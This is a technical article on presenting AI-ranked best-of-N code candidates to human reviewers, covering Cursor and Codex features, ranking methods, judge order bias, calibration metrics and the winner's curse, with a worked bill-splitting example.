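# Showing Model-Ranked Code Candidates to a Human Reviewer: Confidence Flags, Close Calls and Over-Reliance

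## Choosing among several AI-written versions of a code change

AI coding tools can write several versions of the same code change and let a programmer choose one. The programmer describes the change in ordinary language, and the tool gives the description to a coding agent, a language model that can read a project's files, edit them and run commands. The tool starts several runs on identical copies of the project, using different models or repeating the same one. Each finished run produces a candidate, one complete version of the change. Programmers call this practice best-of-N, where N is the number of runs.

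Some tools add a ranker, which is another model or a scoring procedure that orders the candidates from best to worst. The reviewer then sees the candidates, usually as diffs (the lines each one adds and removes), with the top-ranked one marked. The reviewer can accept the marked candidate, take a different one, edit one by hand, or reject them all and write a better request.

Rankers are useful because reading code takes time. In *What's the point of multiple agents?*, a discussion on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, one programmer complained that every additional agent meant another review session for each message. Another found it difficult to read and compare each version's code, and wanted to try out running copies of the program instead. A ranker can reduce that work, but only if the reviewer doesn't read every candidate in full, and the more the reviewer leaves unread, the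 more they rely on the ranker being right.

### Cursor: one winner and a comment

Gomes (2026) recounts in *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, a talk about the redesign of Cursor's best-of-N feature, that Cursor introduced the feature with version 2.0 of its editor in October 2025. Several agents worked on the same task, each in its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of the project's files, so that they could not overwrite one another's edits. At first the tool offered no recommendation. The user read the results and clicked "Apply All" on the preferred one.

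Cursor 2.2, released in December 2025, added multi-agent judging. According to the changelog, *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*, the editor evaluated all the parallel runs, recommended the best solution and added a comment explaining the choice. Judging began only after every agent had finished. A small thumbs-up appeared beside the recommended run.

Under Cursor's launch post on its forum, one user asked whether the judge favoured small changes, a certain coding style or a cheaper model when giving a thumbs-up. A staff member replied that the judge analyses the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm that the solutions are correct, but does not specifically optimise for code size, style, architecture or cost. He added that "best" can be a little subjective. The judge was therefore meant mainly to check correctness, and reviewers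 who cared about the size or architecture of a change still had to assess those themselves.

Cursor described a single winner and a comment, but mentioned no ranking of the losing runs, no score, and no indication of how sure the judge was. Based on that description, a reviewer would have seen the same thumbs-up for a clear winner as for a near tie. A reviewer who saw no thumbs-up could not tell whether the judge was still working or the display was broken. In *How to access multi-agent judging?*, a user wrote that a month after the launch he had never seen a thumbs-up. Staff answered that the icon appears only once the judge has evaluated every option, and that the team also knew of faults in displaying it.

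Cursor 3, released in April 2026, replaced that design with a command, `/best-of-n`, which the user types with the names of the models to run. A parent agent starts one subordinate agent per model, waits for all of them to finish and then, according to Cursor's announcement, "provides commentary" so that the user can pick one result or ask the agent to combine parts of several. Gomes says that he deleted around 15,000 lines of code when he removed the old worktree feature, including the judge, and that about 40 lines of written instructions replaced perhaps 4,000 lines of best-of-N code. The instructions say that the parent agent may grade or criticise the versions and may help the user choose, preferably with a table. Because these steps are optional, the reviewer may get a firm recommendation in one run and a loose comparison in another.

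Many users disliked the redesign, though most of their complaints were about worktrees: slow setup, extra cost, and agents that edited the wrong copy of the project. Some faults affected the comparison of candidates. In */best-of-n does not run parallel model worktrees*, danielcoder reported that the command had started only one agent. Another user then found that all his runs had fallen back to a default model, although he had named three different ones. Anyone choosing among those candidates would have been misinformed about which model wrote each one. Staff later wrote that an update should have fixed the model selection.

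The feature is now more limited. In *Why do I miss 'multi-models' toggle?*, zhaoxi2000 asked about a July 2026 build, and staff replied that the switch for running several models now exists only for new cloud agents, which run on remote machines. To run several models on their own computer, programmers use the `/best-of-n` command, which works only in the classic editor layout. According to Cursor's documentation page *Worktrees*, the command compares the runs but does not merge any of them, so the user has to pick one and apply it.

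### Codex: several attempts and no recommendation

OpenAI launched its coding agent, Codex, on 16 May 2025. *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a cloud-based agent that can work on many tasks in parallel. Within a month, OpenAI added best-of-N, which generates several responses to a single task. Gülen (2025) reported the feature on 16 June in *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*. In its announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, OpenAI invited users to explore possible solutions and "pick the best approach".

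The user chooses among the versions. *Codex CLI features*, OpenAI's guide to the command-line version of Codex, describes an option named `--attempts` that requests between one and four solutions to a task. The guide doesn't mention a ranker, a marked favourite or a comparison. For any change, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* tells users to ask Codex itself to write tests where needed, run the relevant checks, confirm the result and review the work before they accept it.

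*Codex Pro suggestion to the product team* describes one user's workaround for choosing among patches. He requests four versions of a change, then opens a separate conversation with GPT-5, pastes in his original request and all four patches, labeled "code 1", "code 2" and so on, and asks which one best implements what he wanted. He asked OpenAI to build in this ranking step, but nothing in his account suggests that he had measured how often GPT-5's answer was right.

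It is less clear whether Codex still lets users request several versions than whether Cursor does. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Command line options* still listed `--attempts`, with a default of one, under a command labeled experimental, which means OpenAI may change or remove it. But an undated post, *Version button/toggle not present anymore on Codex Web*, reports that the control for requesting several versions had disappeared from the browser interface within the previous two days, so the user had to run the same prompt repeatedly. OpenAI did not reply in the thread.

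### An example: splitting a bill

A function small enough to check by eye shows what can go wrong on such a screen. The programmer's request reads: write `split_cents(total, n)`, which divides a bill of `total` cents among `n` people and returns the list of their shares, as equal as possible and adding up to the bill. Three runs produce three candidates, here in the programming language Python:

```python
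# Candidate A
def split_cents(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n

# Candidate B
def split_cents(total, n):
    share, spare = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1] * spare + [share] * (n - spare)

# Candidate C
def split_cents(total, n):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    share, spare = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1] * spare + [share] * (n - spare)
```

Candidate A uses the operator `//`, which divides and discards the remainder, so everybody gets the same whole share and any leftover cents are lost. Candidate B uses `divmod`, which returns both the share and the remainder, and hands out the leftover cents one by one. Candidate C does the same as Candidate B but adds a special rule for when there are no people to split the bill.

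| Call | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents among 3 (the only visible test) | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30 |
| 100 cents among 3 | 33, 33, 33 | 34, 33, 33 | 34, 33, 33 |
| 100 cents among 0 | error | error | empty list |

All three candidates pass the visible test because 90 divides evenly by 3. Candidate A drops any remainder, so with three people it is right for only one total in three. A reviewer could expose the fault by adding up its shares of 100 cents, which come to 99.

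B and C differ in how they handle zero people, a case the request does not cover. B stops the program with an error, which a programmer would want if zero people can only result from a mistake elsewhere. C lets the program continue with 100 cents assigned to nobody, which may suit a screen that shows an empty table before anyone has joined the bill. The right choice depends on the code that calls the function, so a ranker given only these few lines cannot determine it.

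Now suppose the ranker puts A first, perhaps because A is the shortest candidate that passes the test, and scores A at 0.91, B at 0.84 and C at 0.83.

### The terms, applied to the example

The top pick is the candidate that the ranker puts first, here A. Its ranking score of 0.91 should not be read as a 91 per cent chance that A is correct until someone has compared such scores with how often the scored code worked. The margin is the difference between the top pick's score and the next candidate's, here 0.91 minus 0.84, or 0.07. Whether a margin of 0.07 is large or small depends on the ranker.

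The screen can show two kinds of label. A confidence flag shows that the system has assigned high confidence to its top pick, and might be the words "high confidence" or a percentage beside A. A close-call notice shows that the ranker's scores do not clearly separate two or more candidates. With the scores above, it would most naturally cover B and C, which are 0.01 apart. If the ranker had put B first and C second, the notice would apply to the top pick.

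Over-reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong. A reviewer who accepts A has over-relied, and the code now loses cents. The definition depends only on the outcome, so it covers both the reviewer who clicked without reading and the one who read A carefully but missed the remainder. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, which psychologists studied long before coding agents existed.

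Under-reliance, the opposite error, is rejecting the system's advice when it is right. It would happen here if the ranker put B first but the reviewer chose the incorrect A because it fits on one line. The damage to the program would be the same as before. Teaching reviewers to distrust every top pick in order to reduce over-reliance would cause more of these errors, and the ranker would no longer save anyone work.

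### Two questions behind one label

A reviewer may want to know whether a marked candidate is correct or whether it is better than the next one, and the answers can differ. The cases below pair the candidates in various orders and add two more: a copy of A with renamed variables, and a careless version that always divides by three and returns three shares, regardless of the number of people. Both of these pass the visible test.

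| Top pick | Next candidate | Is the top pick correct? | Is it better than the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | yes | yes |
| A | B | no | no |
| B | C | yes | depends on the calling code |
| A | the renamed copy of A | no | no, they are equal |
| A | the version that always divides by three | no | yes |

The last row shows how a confidence flag can mislead a reviewer. A ranker could correctly put A far ahead of the version that always divides by three, because A at least returns the right number of shares. If the designer labels that wide margin "high confidence", the reviewer could reasonably conclude that A works, when the margin is evidence only that A is better than the other version.

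Close-call notices have a similar weakness, because two candidates can be close when both are wrong. A notice on B and C would be true and useful, since both split the bill properly and the reviewer should check what happens with zero people. A notice on A and its renamed copy would be just as true, but a reviewer who took it to mean that either choice was fine would approve code that loses the cent, whichever one they picked.

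Cursor's thumbs-up did not separate the two questions. The company presented the marked run as the best solution, which is a comparison, but its staff described a judge that tried to confirm that the solutions were correct. If the mark had appeared beside A, the reviewer could not have told whether the judge had found A correct or only preferable to B and C.

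## What the ranking score measures and how often the top pick is right

The score of 0.91 that put Candidate A first in the bill-splitting example could have come from several different calculations. Some rankers measure how predictable the code is, some count how many other candidates agree with it, and others report a language model's assessment of it. Any of them can give a high score to code that doesn't work, so a designer has to find out how often the top pick is right before labeling it.

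Most of the measurements below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A coding agent writes a patch for each problem, and the patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent never saw. The benchmark has known flaws, and OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. These flaws make the absolute success rates doubtful. Comparisons between rankers that chose from the same candidates are safer, because the same tests were used for all of them.

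### Token probabilities

A language model writes code in tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A ranker can use these probabilities to score each candidate by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, then put the candidate with the highest average first. This score measures how predictable the code was, given the request and the rest of the model's input.

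Predictable code can be wrong. Candidate A's only line, `return [total // n] * n`, follows a common pattern, and that alone could put it first. If the ranker summed the logarithms instead of averaging them, each extra token would lower a candidate's score, so A would also gain from being the shortest.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this calculation in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, using a small separate model, CodeGen-350M, rather than the models that had written the patches. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, they pooled the patches that six coding systems had submitted. Choosing the most predictable patch solved 390 of the 500 problems, while choosing at random would solve 388 on average. On Defects4J, a set of 371 Java bugs, the most predictable patch passed the tests for 30 bugs, while a random choice would have passed for about 47. The generator's own probabilities might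 do better than an outside model's, but these results give no reason to show such a score to a reviewer as a sign of correctness.

### Agreement on the same tests

A ranker can also run all the candidates on the same inputs and group those that return the same outputs. Each candidate's score is the size of its group. This works if candidates agree on the right outputs more often than on any particular set of wrong ones. It fails if the inputs don't expose a candidate's fault, or if several candidates make the same mistake.

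Both failures can put A first. All three candidates return the same shares on the visible test, so they get the same score, and a tie-break rule that favours shorter code would choose A. Running the candidates on 100 cents among three would fix this, because B and C return the same shares and A returns different ones. But if the candidates had been A, its renamed copy and B, the two faulty versions would have ranked above the correct one because their outputs match.

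Yang and colleagues tested a related method from Agentless, a program-repair system. It discards patches that fail the project's existing tests, then picks the patch whose exact text appears most often among those left. It solved 392 problems, only four more than random choice, with testing estimated to take more than six minutes per problem. Voting on exact text is stricter than voting on outputs, since two correct patches that differ in a variable name count as disagreeing. A looser rule, picking the patch whose text overlaps most with the others, solved 403 without running any tests.

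### A separate score for each candidate

A trained verifier takes the request and one candidate and returns a score. Its developers train it on examples of good and bad code, and it may do poorly on code unlike those examples. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AceCodeRM, a verifier trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad code written by GPT-4o. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from newer models. The larger version of AceCodeRM scored the correct answer higher in 55.3 per cent of cases on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

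A rubric divides the score into checks that a person can read. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore the project and write a checklist, with a weight from 1 to 3 for each item. A second model read each patch and marked every item as met or not met, without running any code. The score is the weight of the items met divided by the weight of all items. A small rubric for `split_cents`, marked correctly, might look like this:

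| Item | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to the bill | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| There is one share per person | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| The shares differ by at most one cent | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| There is no code beyond what the request needs | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Score | 9 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

B ranks first here. But if the grading model misses the remainder, it will mark the first item as met for A, and it may then treat B's handling of leftover cents as unnecessary code. A would score 1.00 and B 0.89, and the reviewer would see every item ticked for A, the candidate that loses money.

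A randomly chosen patch that passed the hidden tests had a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing patch about 89 per cent of the time. That figure pools patches for different problems, so it doesn't measure how well the score separates rival patches for the same problem.

Some patches passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-5 to examine the checklist items these patches had failed. It classed 54 per cent of the failures as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46 per cent included items that required one particular fix. A low score on working code can therefore reflect a real weakness or an overly specific checklist. No programmer checked GPT-5's classification.

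### Comparison in pairs

In this literature, a judge is a language model that receives the request and two candidates and picks the better one. With more than two candidates, the ranker runs several comparisons and counts the wins. Comparing candidates directly avoids many of the ties that occur when each is scored separately. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models grade solutions one at a time from 1 to 5, the models gave the correct and incorrect solutions the same grade in 37 to 60 per cent of pairs, depending on the model.

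They then compared 26 judges on 5,352 pairs from competition-style programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 82 per cent, while several models that don't reason at length before answering stayed below 60. A further test, closer to best-of-N, required the judge to prefer a correct solution to every incorrect one among five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed this in 82 per cent of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the code, but in only 42 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro had written it itself. Different problems remained in the two sets, which may explain part of the gap. Newer judges may well do better, but these tests were also easier than a real screen because every comparison contained a correct answer.

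*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) refined the method by having the judge grade both candidates on a 20-step scale and averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge puts 60 per cent on grade 5 and 40 per cent on grade 4, the score is 4.6, whereas an ordinary ranker would record 5. The method also repeats each comparison and averages over three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain errors.

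In their case study, they compared a correct and a faulty attempt at one database task 100 times. A judge using an ordinary five-point scale favoured the correct attempt 12 times, tied the two 88 times and never favoured the faulty one. The averaged 20-step score was higher for the correct attempt 77 times and for the faulty one 23 times, with no ties. The finer score is better for automatic selection, because the program has to pick something. On a review screen, the ties would have been useful because they could have produced a close-call notice instead of 23 wrong top picks.

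To count wins, Kwok and colleagues scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and turn each pair into a preference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With A at 0.91 and B at 0.84, this gives 0.52, almost an even split. Since the scores can differ by at most 1, the result cannot exceed 0.73. The result can be used to add up wins, but like the ranking score, it is not the chance of being right.

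### The share of the possible gain

A ranker is worth its cost only if it does better than picking a candidate at random, and it can't do better than the candidates allow. Both limits enter the share of the possible gain that selection captures:

share captured = (selected − random) / (best possible − random)

"Selected" is the percentage of tasks on which the top pick is correct. "Random" is the average success rate of the candidates, and "best possible" is the percentage of tasks with at least one correct candidate. A share of 0 means that the ranker does no better than chance, and a negative share means that it does worse. A share of 1 means that it picks a correct candidate whenever there is one.

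For SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues took one candidate each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The pool average was 76.1 per cent, the top pick was correct on 78.2 per cent of problems, and the best possible result was 84.4 per cent. The ranker therefore achieved 2.1 points of a possible 8.3-point gain over the pool average, or about a quarter. Always taking the patch from Claude Opus 4.5 would have given 76.8 per cent, so the ranker beat the best single model by 1.4 points, or seven problems in 500. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, the same method with five candidates achieved 38 per cent of the possible gain.

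Yang and colleagues' own system, PatchFusion, did much better on their pool. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names, chooses a representative from the strongest group, and keeps the edits that recur in several candidates. It solved 426 problems, compared with 388 for random choice and a best possible result of 443. They describe this as 96.2 per cent of the best possible result, but random choice would score 88 per cent on that measure. PatchFusion achieved 69 per cent of the possible gain over random choice.

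Not all of that came from ranking, because PatchFusion can also build a patch that none of the agents submitted. For one bug in the web framework Django, all six candidates failed, but PatchFusion assembled a working patch from parts of them. Without the building step, it solved 421 problems and achieved 60 per cent of the possible gain. A reviewer who receives an assembled patch should know that no agent produced it as a whole and that PatchFusion runs no tests before choosing it.

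The table gives the formula's results for the three studies. The figures for Raghavendra and colleagues' study come from 16 attempts per problem by Qwen3-Coder, a much weaker generator.

| Study | Ranker | Random | Selected | Best possible | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | pairwise judge with averaged grades | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues | most predictable code | 77.6% | 78.0% | 88.6% | 4% |
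| | existing tests, then a vote | 77.6% | 78.4% | 88.6% | 7% |
| | language model choosing from the whole list | 77.6% | 79.2% | 88.6% | 15% |
| | most similar to the other patches | 77.6% | 80.6% | 88.6% | 27% |
| | PatchFusion | 77.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 69% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | most similar to the other patches | 39.6% | 47.6% | 65.6% | 31% |
| | tests written by an agent | 39.6% | 49.0% | 65.6% | 36% |
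| | similarity to a patch written by a stronger agent | 39.6% | 49.6% | 65.6% | 38% |
| | language model scoring each patch | 39.6% | 50.2% | 65.6% | 41% |
| | rubric | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |

The share of the possible gain that a ranker captures isn't directly comparable across studies, because the candidate pools differ in size and quality. A ranker can also capture a high share and still have an unreliable top pick. The rubric captured more than half of the possible gain, but its top pick was wrong on 46 per cent of problems, while Kwok and colleagues' ranker captured only a quarter and its top pick was wrong on 22 per cent. The error rate matters more to someone deciding whether to accept the patch.

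The best-possible figure also shows what a reviewer can do about a wrong top pick. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, 15.6 per cent of problems had no correct candidate, and on another 6.2 per cent the ranker chose a wrong candidate over a correct one. So in roughly seven of ten cases with a wrong top pick, switching to another candidate would not have helped, and the reviewer would have had to repair a patch or reject them all.

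Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, use almost the same formula and report a much higher share, 78.3 per cent, for eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano. Their starting point, 67.0 per cent, came from a separate single run rather than the average of the eight attempts, so the share could be somewhat too high or too low. In another experiment, more useful to a designer, they gave the judge access to the project's files while keeping the candidates fixed, and the share rose from 24 to 40 per cent. Such access could also help a judge choose between B and C, since that choice depends on the calling code.

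### Verdicts that change with the order

Swapping the order of two candidates can change a judge's verdict. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 14 per cent depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to pick the second candidate in all three of their tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) examined the effect of order more closely, using the pairs from CodeJudgeBench. Its smallest general-purpose judge, Qwen3-4B, chose the correct code in 67.5 per cent of cases when it came first and 75.4 per cent when it came second. For code repairs the figures were 74.4 and 79.8 per cent, and for tests 58.4 and 71.1 per cent. These averages probably understate how often order changes the judge's choice, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

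They also added a short note describing the two candidates and left the code itself unchanged. For code generation, Qwen3-4B's accuracy moved as follows:

| Note about the first candidate | Accuracy when the correct code is first | Accuracy when the correct code is second |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| it is a refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| it is longer and more detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |

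The word "refined" shifted verdicts towards the first candidate whether or not it was correct, and the note about length shifted them away from it. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and Zhao and colleagues report that a generic Qwen set-up returned a verdict in the required form on only about 44 per cent of inputs. A distracting note also lowered the accuracy of their GPT judge, a larger commercial model, on tests from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent.

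A pairwise judge could rank A above B because of the order in which they were shown, or because the agent that wrote A called it a refined solution and the ranker passed that description along. Designers can remove such descriptions and run every comparison in both orders. Kwok and colleagues begin their tournament by placing each candidate once in each position, so that a general preference for one position tends to cancel out. The ranker should also record when the judge chooses A in one order and B in the other, because averaging the two results hides that the judge has not separated the candidates.

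### Correct code and preferred code

All the results so far concern correctness as measured by tests. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges could predict which of two answers a developer had chosen. It used about 500 choices in each of three settings: code completion, edits made on instruction, and programming questions in a chat. The best judges beat chance by 18 percentage points for completions, 17 for chat and only 6 for edits.

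Those figures leave out every pair where the judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped. Mittal and colleagues also report plain accuracy, which is much lower for most judges and falls to 19 per cent for one of them in chat. Guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, so this measure probably counts a changed verdict as an error. If it does, the best result for edits, 56 per cent, covers only about 57 per cent of the pairs, because the judge changed its verdict on the rest. A ranker in real use has to show the reviewer something for those pairs too, even if only a close-call notice.

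Part of the shortfall arises because developers disagree with each other. In a sample of 30 examples per setting, the human annotators' majority choice matched the original developer's in 83 per cent of completions, 70 per cent of chats and 67 per cent of edits. Judges also weighed qualities differently from developers. In chat, they favoured longer explanations of the code, while developers favoured shorter ones.

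Mispredicting a programmer's preference is a different error from failing to find correct code. If a judge puts B first and the programmer takes C because an empty table is normal in their program, the judge has mispredicted the preference, but with B the bill still adds up. If the judge puts A first, it has chosen code that loses cents, even if the programmer likes A best. A tool that records only which candidate the programmer accepts would count the first case as a ranking failure and the second as a success.

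## Deciding when to show "confident" and when "too close to call"

A ranker whose top pick is right on 78 per cent of problems may be almost always right on some kinds of problem and little better than a guess on others. A confidence flag is useful only if it marks the problems where the ranker is almost always right, so the designer has to know how often flagged picks are correct. For a close-call notice, the designer has to know whether the ranker would pick the same candidate if it compared the two again, and the raw ranking score doesn't provide either measurement.

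### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. A perfectly calibrated system satisfies

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

for every value of p. Of all the picks it marks 90%, 90 per cent prove correct, just as it should rain on 70 per cent of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain.

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A team looks back at 400 top picks that its ranker scored at 0.9 or more and finds that 312 were correct. A "confident" flag on these picks would have been right 78 per cent of the time, so showing "90%" beside each one would have overstated their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

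Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the picks into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of picks in the bin:

ECE = Σ (picks in bin / all picks) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here there is only one bin, so the ECE is |0.78 − 0.90|, or 0.12. The Brier score uses no bins. It averages the squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one:

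Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Each correct pick adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong pick adds 0.81, which gives an average of 0.186. Lower is better.

The team could bring the ECE down to zero by changing the label to "78%". But the reviewer would then see the same number on the 312 good picks and the 88 bad ones, and would be no better able to tell them apart. The skill score exposes this by comparing the Brier score with that of a system that always states the overall success rate q:

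skill score = 1 − Brier score / (q × (1 − q))

The "90%" label has a skill score of −0.08 and the "78%" label has exactly 0, while a perfect forecast scores 1. Small positive scores can still be useful. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) reports that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

### How well code models' confidence tracks correctness

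Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now long out of date, on completing lines, writing functions and repairing bugs. Line completions with an average token probability above 90 per cent passed their tests only 52 per cent of the time. Asking the models to state their confidence was no better. GPT-3.5's stated confidence in its line completions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42, and only about a third of those completions worked. Without any correction, the best skill score in the study was about 0.05.

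A code revision mostly copies existing code, so most of its tokens are easy to predict, and an average over all of them can hide the one or two where the model was unsure. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored each revision by its least probable token. It tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used past outcomes to convert the scores to probabilities.

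On bug repair, the scores based on whole-sequence averages fell into at most three of ten confidence bins, so they barely distinguished one repair from another. The least-probable-token score covered five to nine bins, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.07. A repair counted as correct only if it was identical to the developer's own fix, so a working repair written differently counted as wrong. On revisions that answer a reviewer's comment, the same score had an ECE mostly between 0.13 and 0.21. The researchers had fitted the conversion on one collection of review comments and tested it on another, which may explain part of the larger error.

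Confidence can also apply to a single line. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had stronger models repair faulty programs with as few changes as possible, then tried to predict which lines would need changing. They trained a small predictor on the internal states of a half-billion-parameter model as it processed the code. For programs by GPT-4o, the predictor's skill score was 0.19 after rescaling, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o's own token probabilities. The score fell to 0.08 on programming tasks from real GitHub projects when they left those tasks out of the training data. Such a predictor could direct a reviewer to the line with `//` in Candidate A, but it would need training examples from code like the team's own.

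The results for security are much worse. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 125 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities in real projects. After writing each patch, the model stated its confidence that the patch was secure. The ECE was between 0.70 and 0.73. Depending on the model, 70 to 83 per cent of all patches were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8. The study also counted a patch as insecure if it failed to build or broke the project's tests, so not all of these patches were open to attack. The models are small or older, and current models may do better, but a designer would need measurements before assuming so.

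For a set of self-contained tasks in the same study, Siddiq and colleagues used the share of 20 attempts that passed the security tests as the confidence in each attempt. This method had an ECE near zero because the confidence is calculated from the outcomes themselves. It would still be useless on a review screen, since every attempt at a task gets the same number and a reviewer couldn't use it to choose between them.

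### Rescaling on past outcomes

A designer with a record of past scores and outcomes can convert new scores into probabilities. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × score + b))

A fitting program finds the w and b that make the probabilities match the past outcomes as closely as possible. With invented values of w = 12 and b = −9.6, Candidate A's score of 0.91 would become 79 per cent and B's 0.84 would become 62 per cent.

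Isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. It merges neighbouring groups whose success rates are out of order. If picks scored around 0.92 had succeeded 80 per cent of the time and an equal number scored around 0.94 had succeeded only 76 per cent of the time, both groups would get 78 per cent. Because the method assumes no particular curve, it is more likely to fit chance variation when the record is short.

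Spiess and colleagues found that even Platt scaling could need more than 64 outcomes before the rescaled scores beat using the overall success rate for every pick, and that results kept improving into the hundreds. They also found that rescaling can make a weak score look good. It reduced the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but the skill score of GPT-3.5's average token probability on line completion rose only to 0.08. When a score contains little information, the fitted curve flattens and gives nearly every pick the overall success rate, like the "78%" label.

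A conversion fitted on one kind of work may also fail on another. Spiess and colleagues fitted a conversion on one set of function-writing problems and applied it to another set, and the skill score fell only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12. When they applied a conversion fitted on line completions to function writing, the score fell from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than quoting the overall success rate. A team should therefore check the conversion again whenever it changes its ranker, its coding models or the kind of task it gives them. Lin and colleagues fitted separate curves to groups of similar revisions. This reduced the error further, most clearly for review comments, but it requires outcomes from each group.

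Finally, rescaling doesn't improve the ranking. Both methods preserve the order of the scores, apart from ties that isotonic regression may create, so Candidate A would stay ahead of B. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows the effect in models that classify functions as vulnerable or defective. For one signal from CodeBERT, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 12.9 to about 2.2 per cent but hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions that remained after the least certain ones were rejected. Some wrong predictions kept their high confidence, and a review screen would flag them as confident.

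### Calibrating on top picks alone

The invented record of 400 contains only top picks because selection changes what a score means. Suppose each ranking score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise. Noise that raises a candidate's score also makes the ranker more likely to select it, so the top pick's score tends to overstate its quality. Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

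If N candidates are equally good and the noise is independent and follows a normal distribution, the top score exceeds the true quality by the following amounts on average:

| Number of candidates | Expected excess, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 |

If every candidate has a true quality of 0.80 and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the top pick will score about 0.85 on average with four candidates and about 0.87 with eight. The extra candidates raise the displayed score even though the code is no better.

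When the candidates do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected overstatement as

(1 − h) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores among rival candidates, h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the figure from the table. If real differences and noise both have a standard deviation of 0.05, then h is 0.5, σ is 0.071, and the top score of four is about 0.036 too high.

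Hu and Tang tested this on instructions that language models had rewritten for themselves. They compared four versions at a time, chose the best on a small set of tasks, and measured it again on other tasks. When they used 16 tasks to choose, only 1 to 51 per cent of the winner's lead over the average version remained on the other tasks, depending on the setting. A ranker that scores patches on a handful of tests or judge verdicts makes the same kind of selection, though the study did not test patches.

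Candidates for the same request often share mistakes. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that related candidates can behave like a smaller number of independent ones, which would make the excess smaller. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit on the excess of √(2 ln N) standard deviations for N candidates, or 1.67 for four. This limit holds for candidates of unequal quality and a wider range of noise. A designer who needs an actual success rate still has to measure it.

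It may seem enough to convert scores into probabilities using all past candidates, since there are more of them. A second invented record shows the danger. A team has ten past tasks with four candidates each:

- On eight tasks, all four candidates work and score above 0.9.
- On the other two, all four candidates are faulty, and one of them scores above 0.9.

Of the 34 candidates above 0.9, 32 (94 per cent) work, but only eight of the ten top picks (80 per cent) do. The easy tasks contribute four successes each to the first figure and one each to the second. Reviewers see one top pick per task, so the flag's success rate is 80 per cent.

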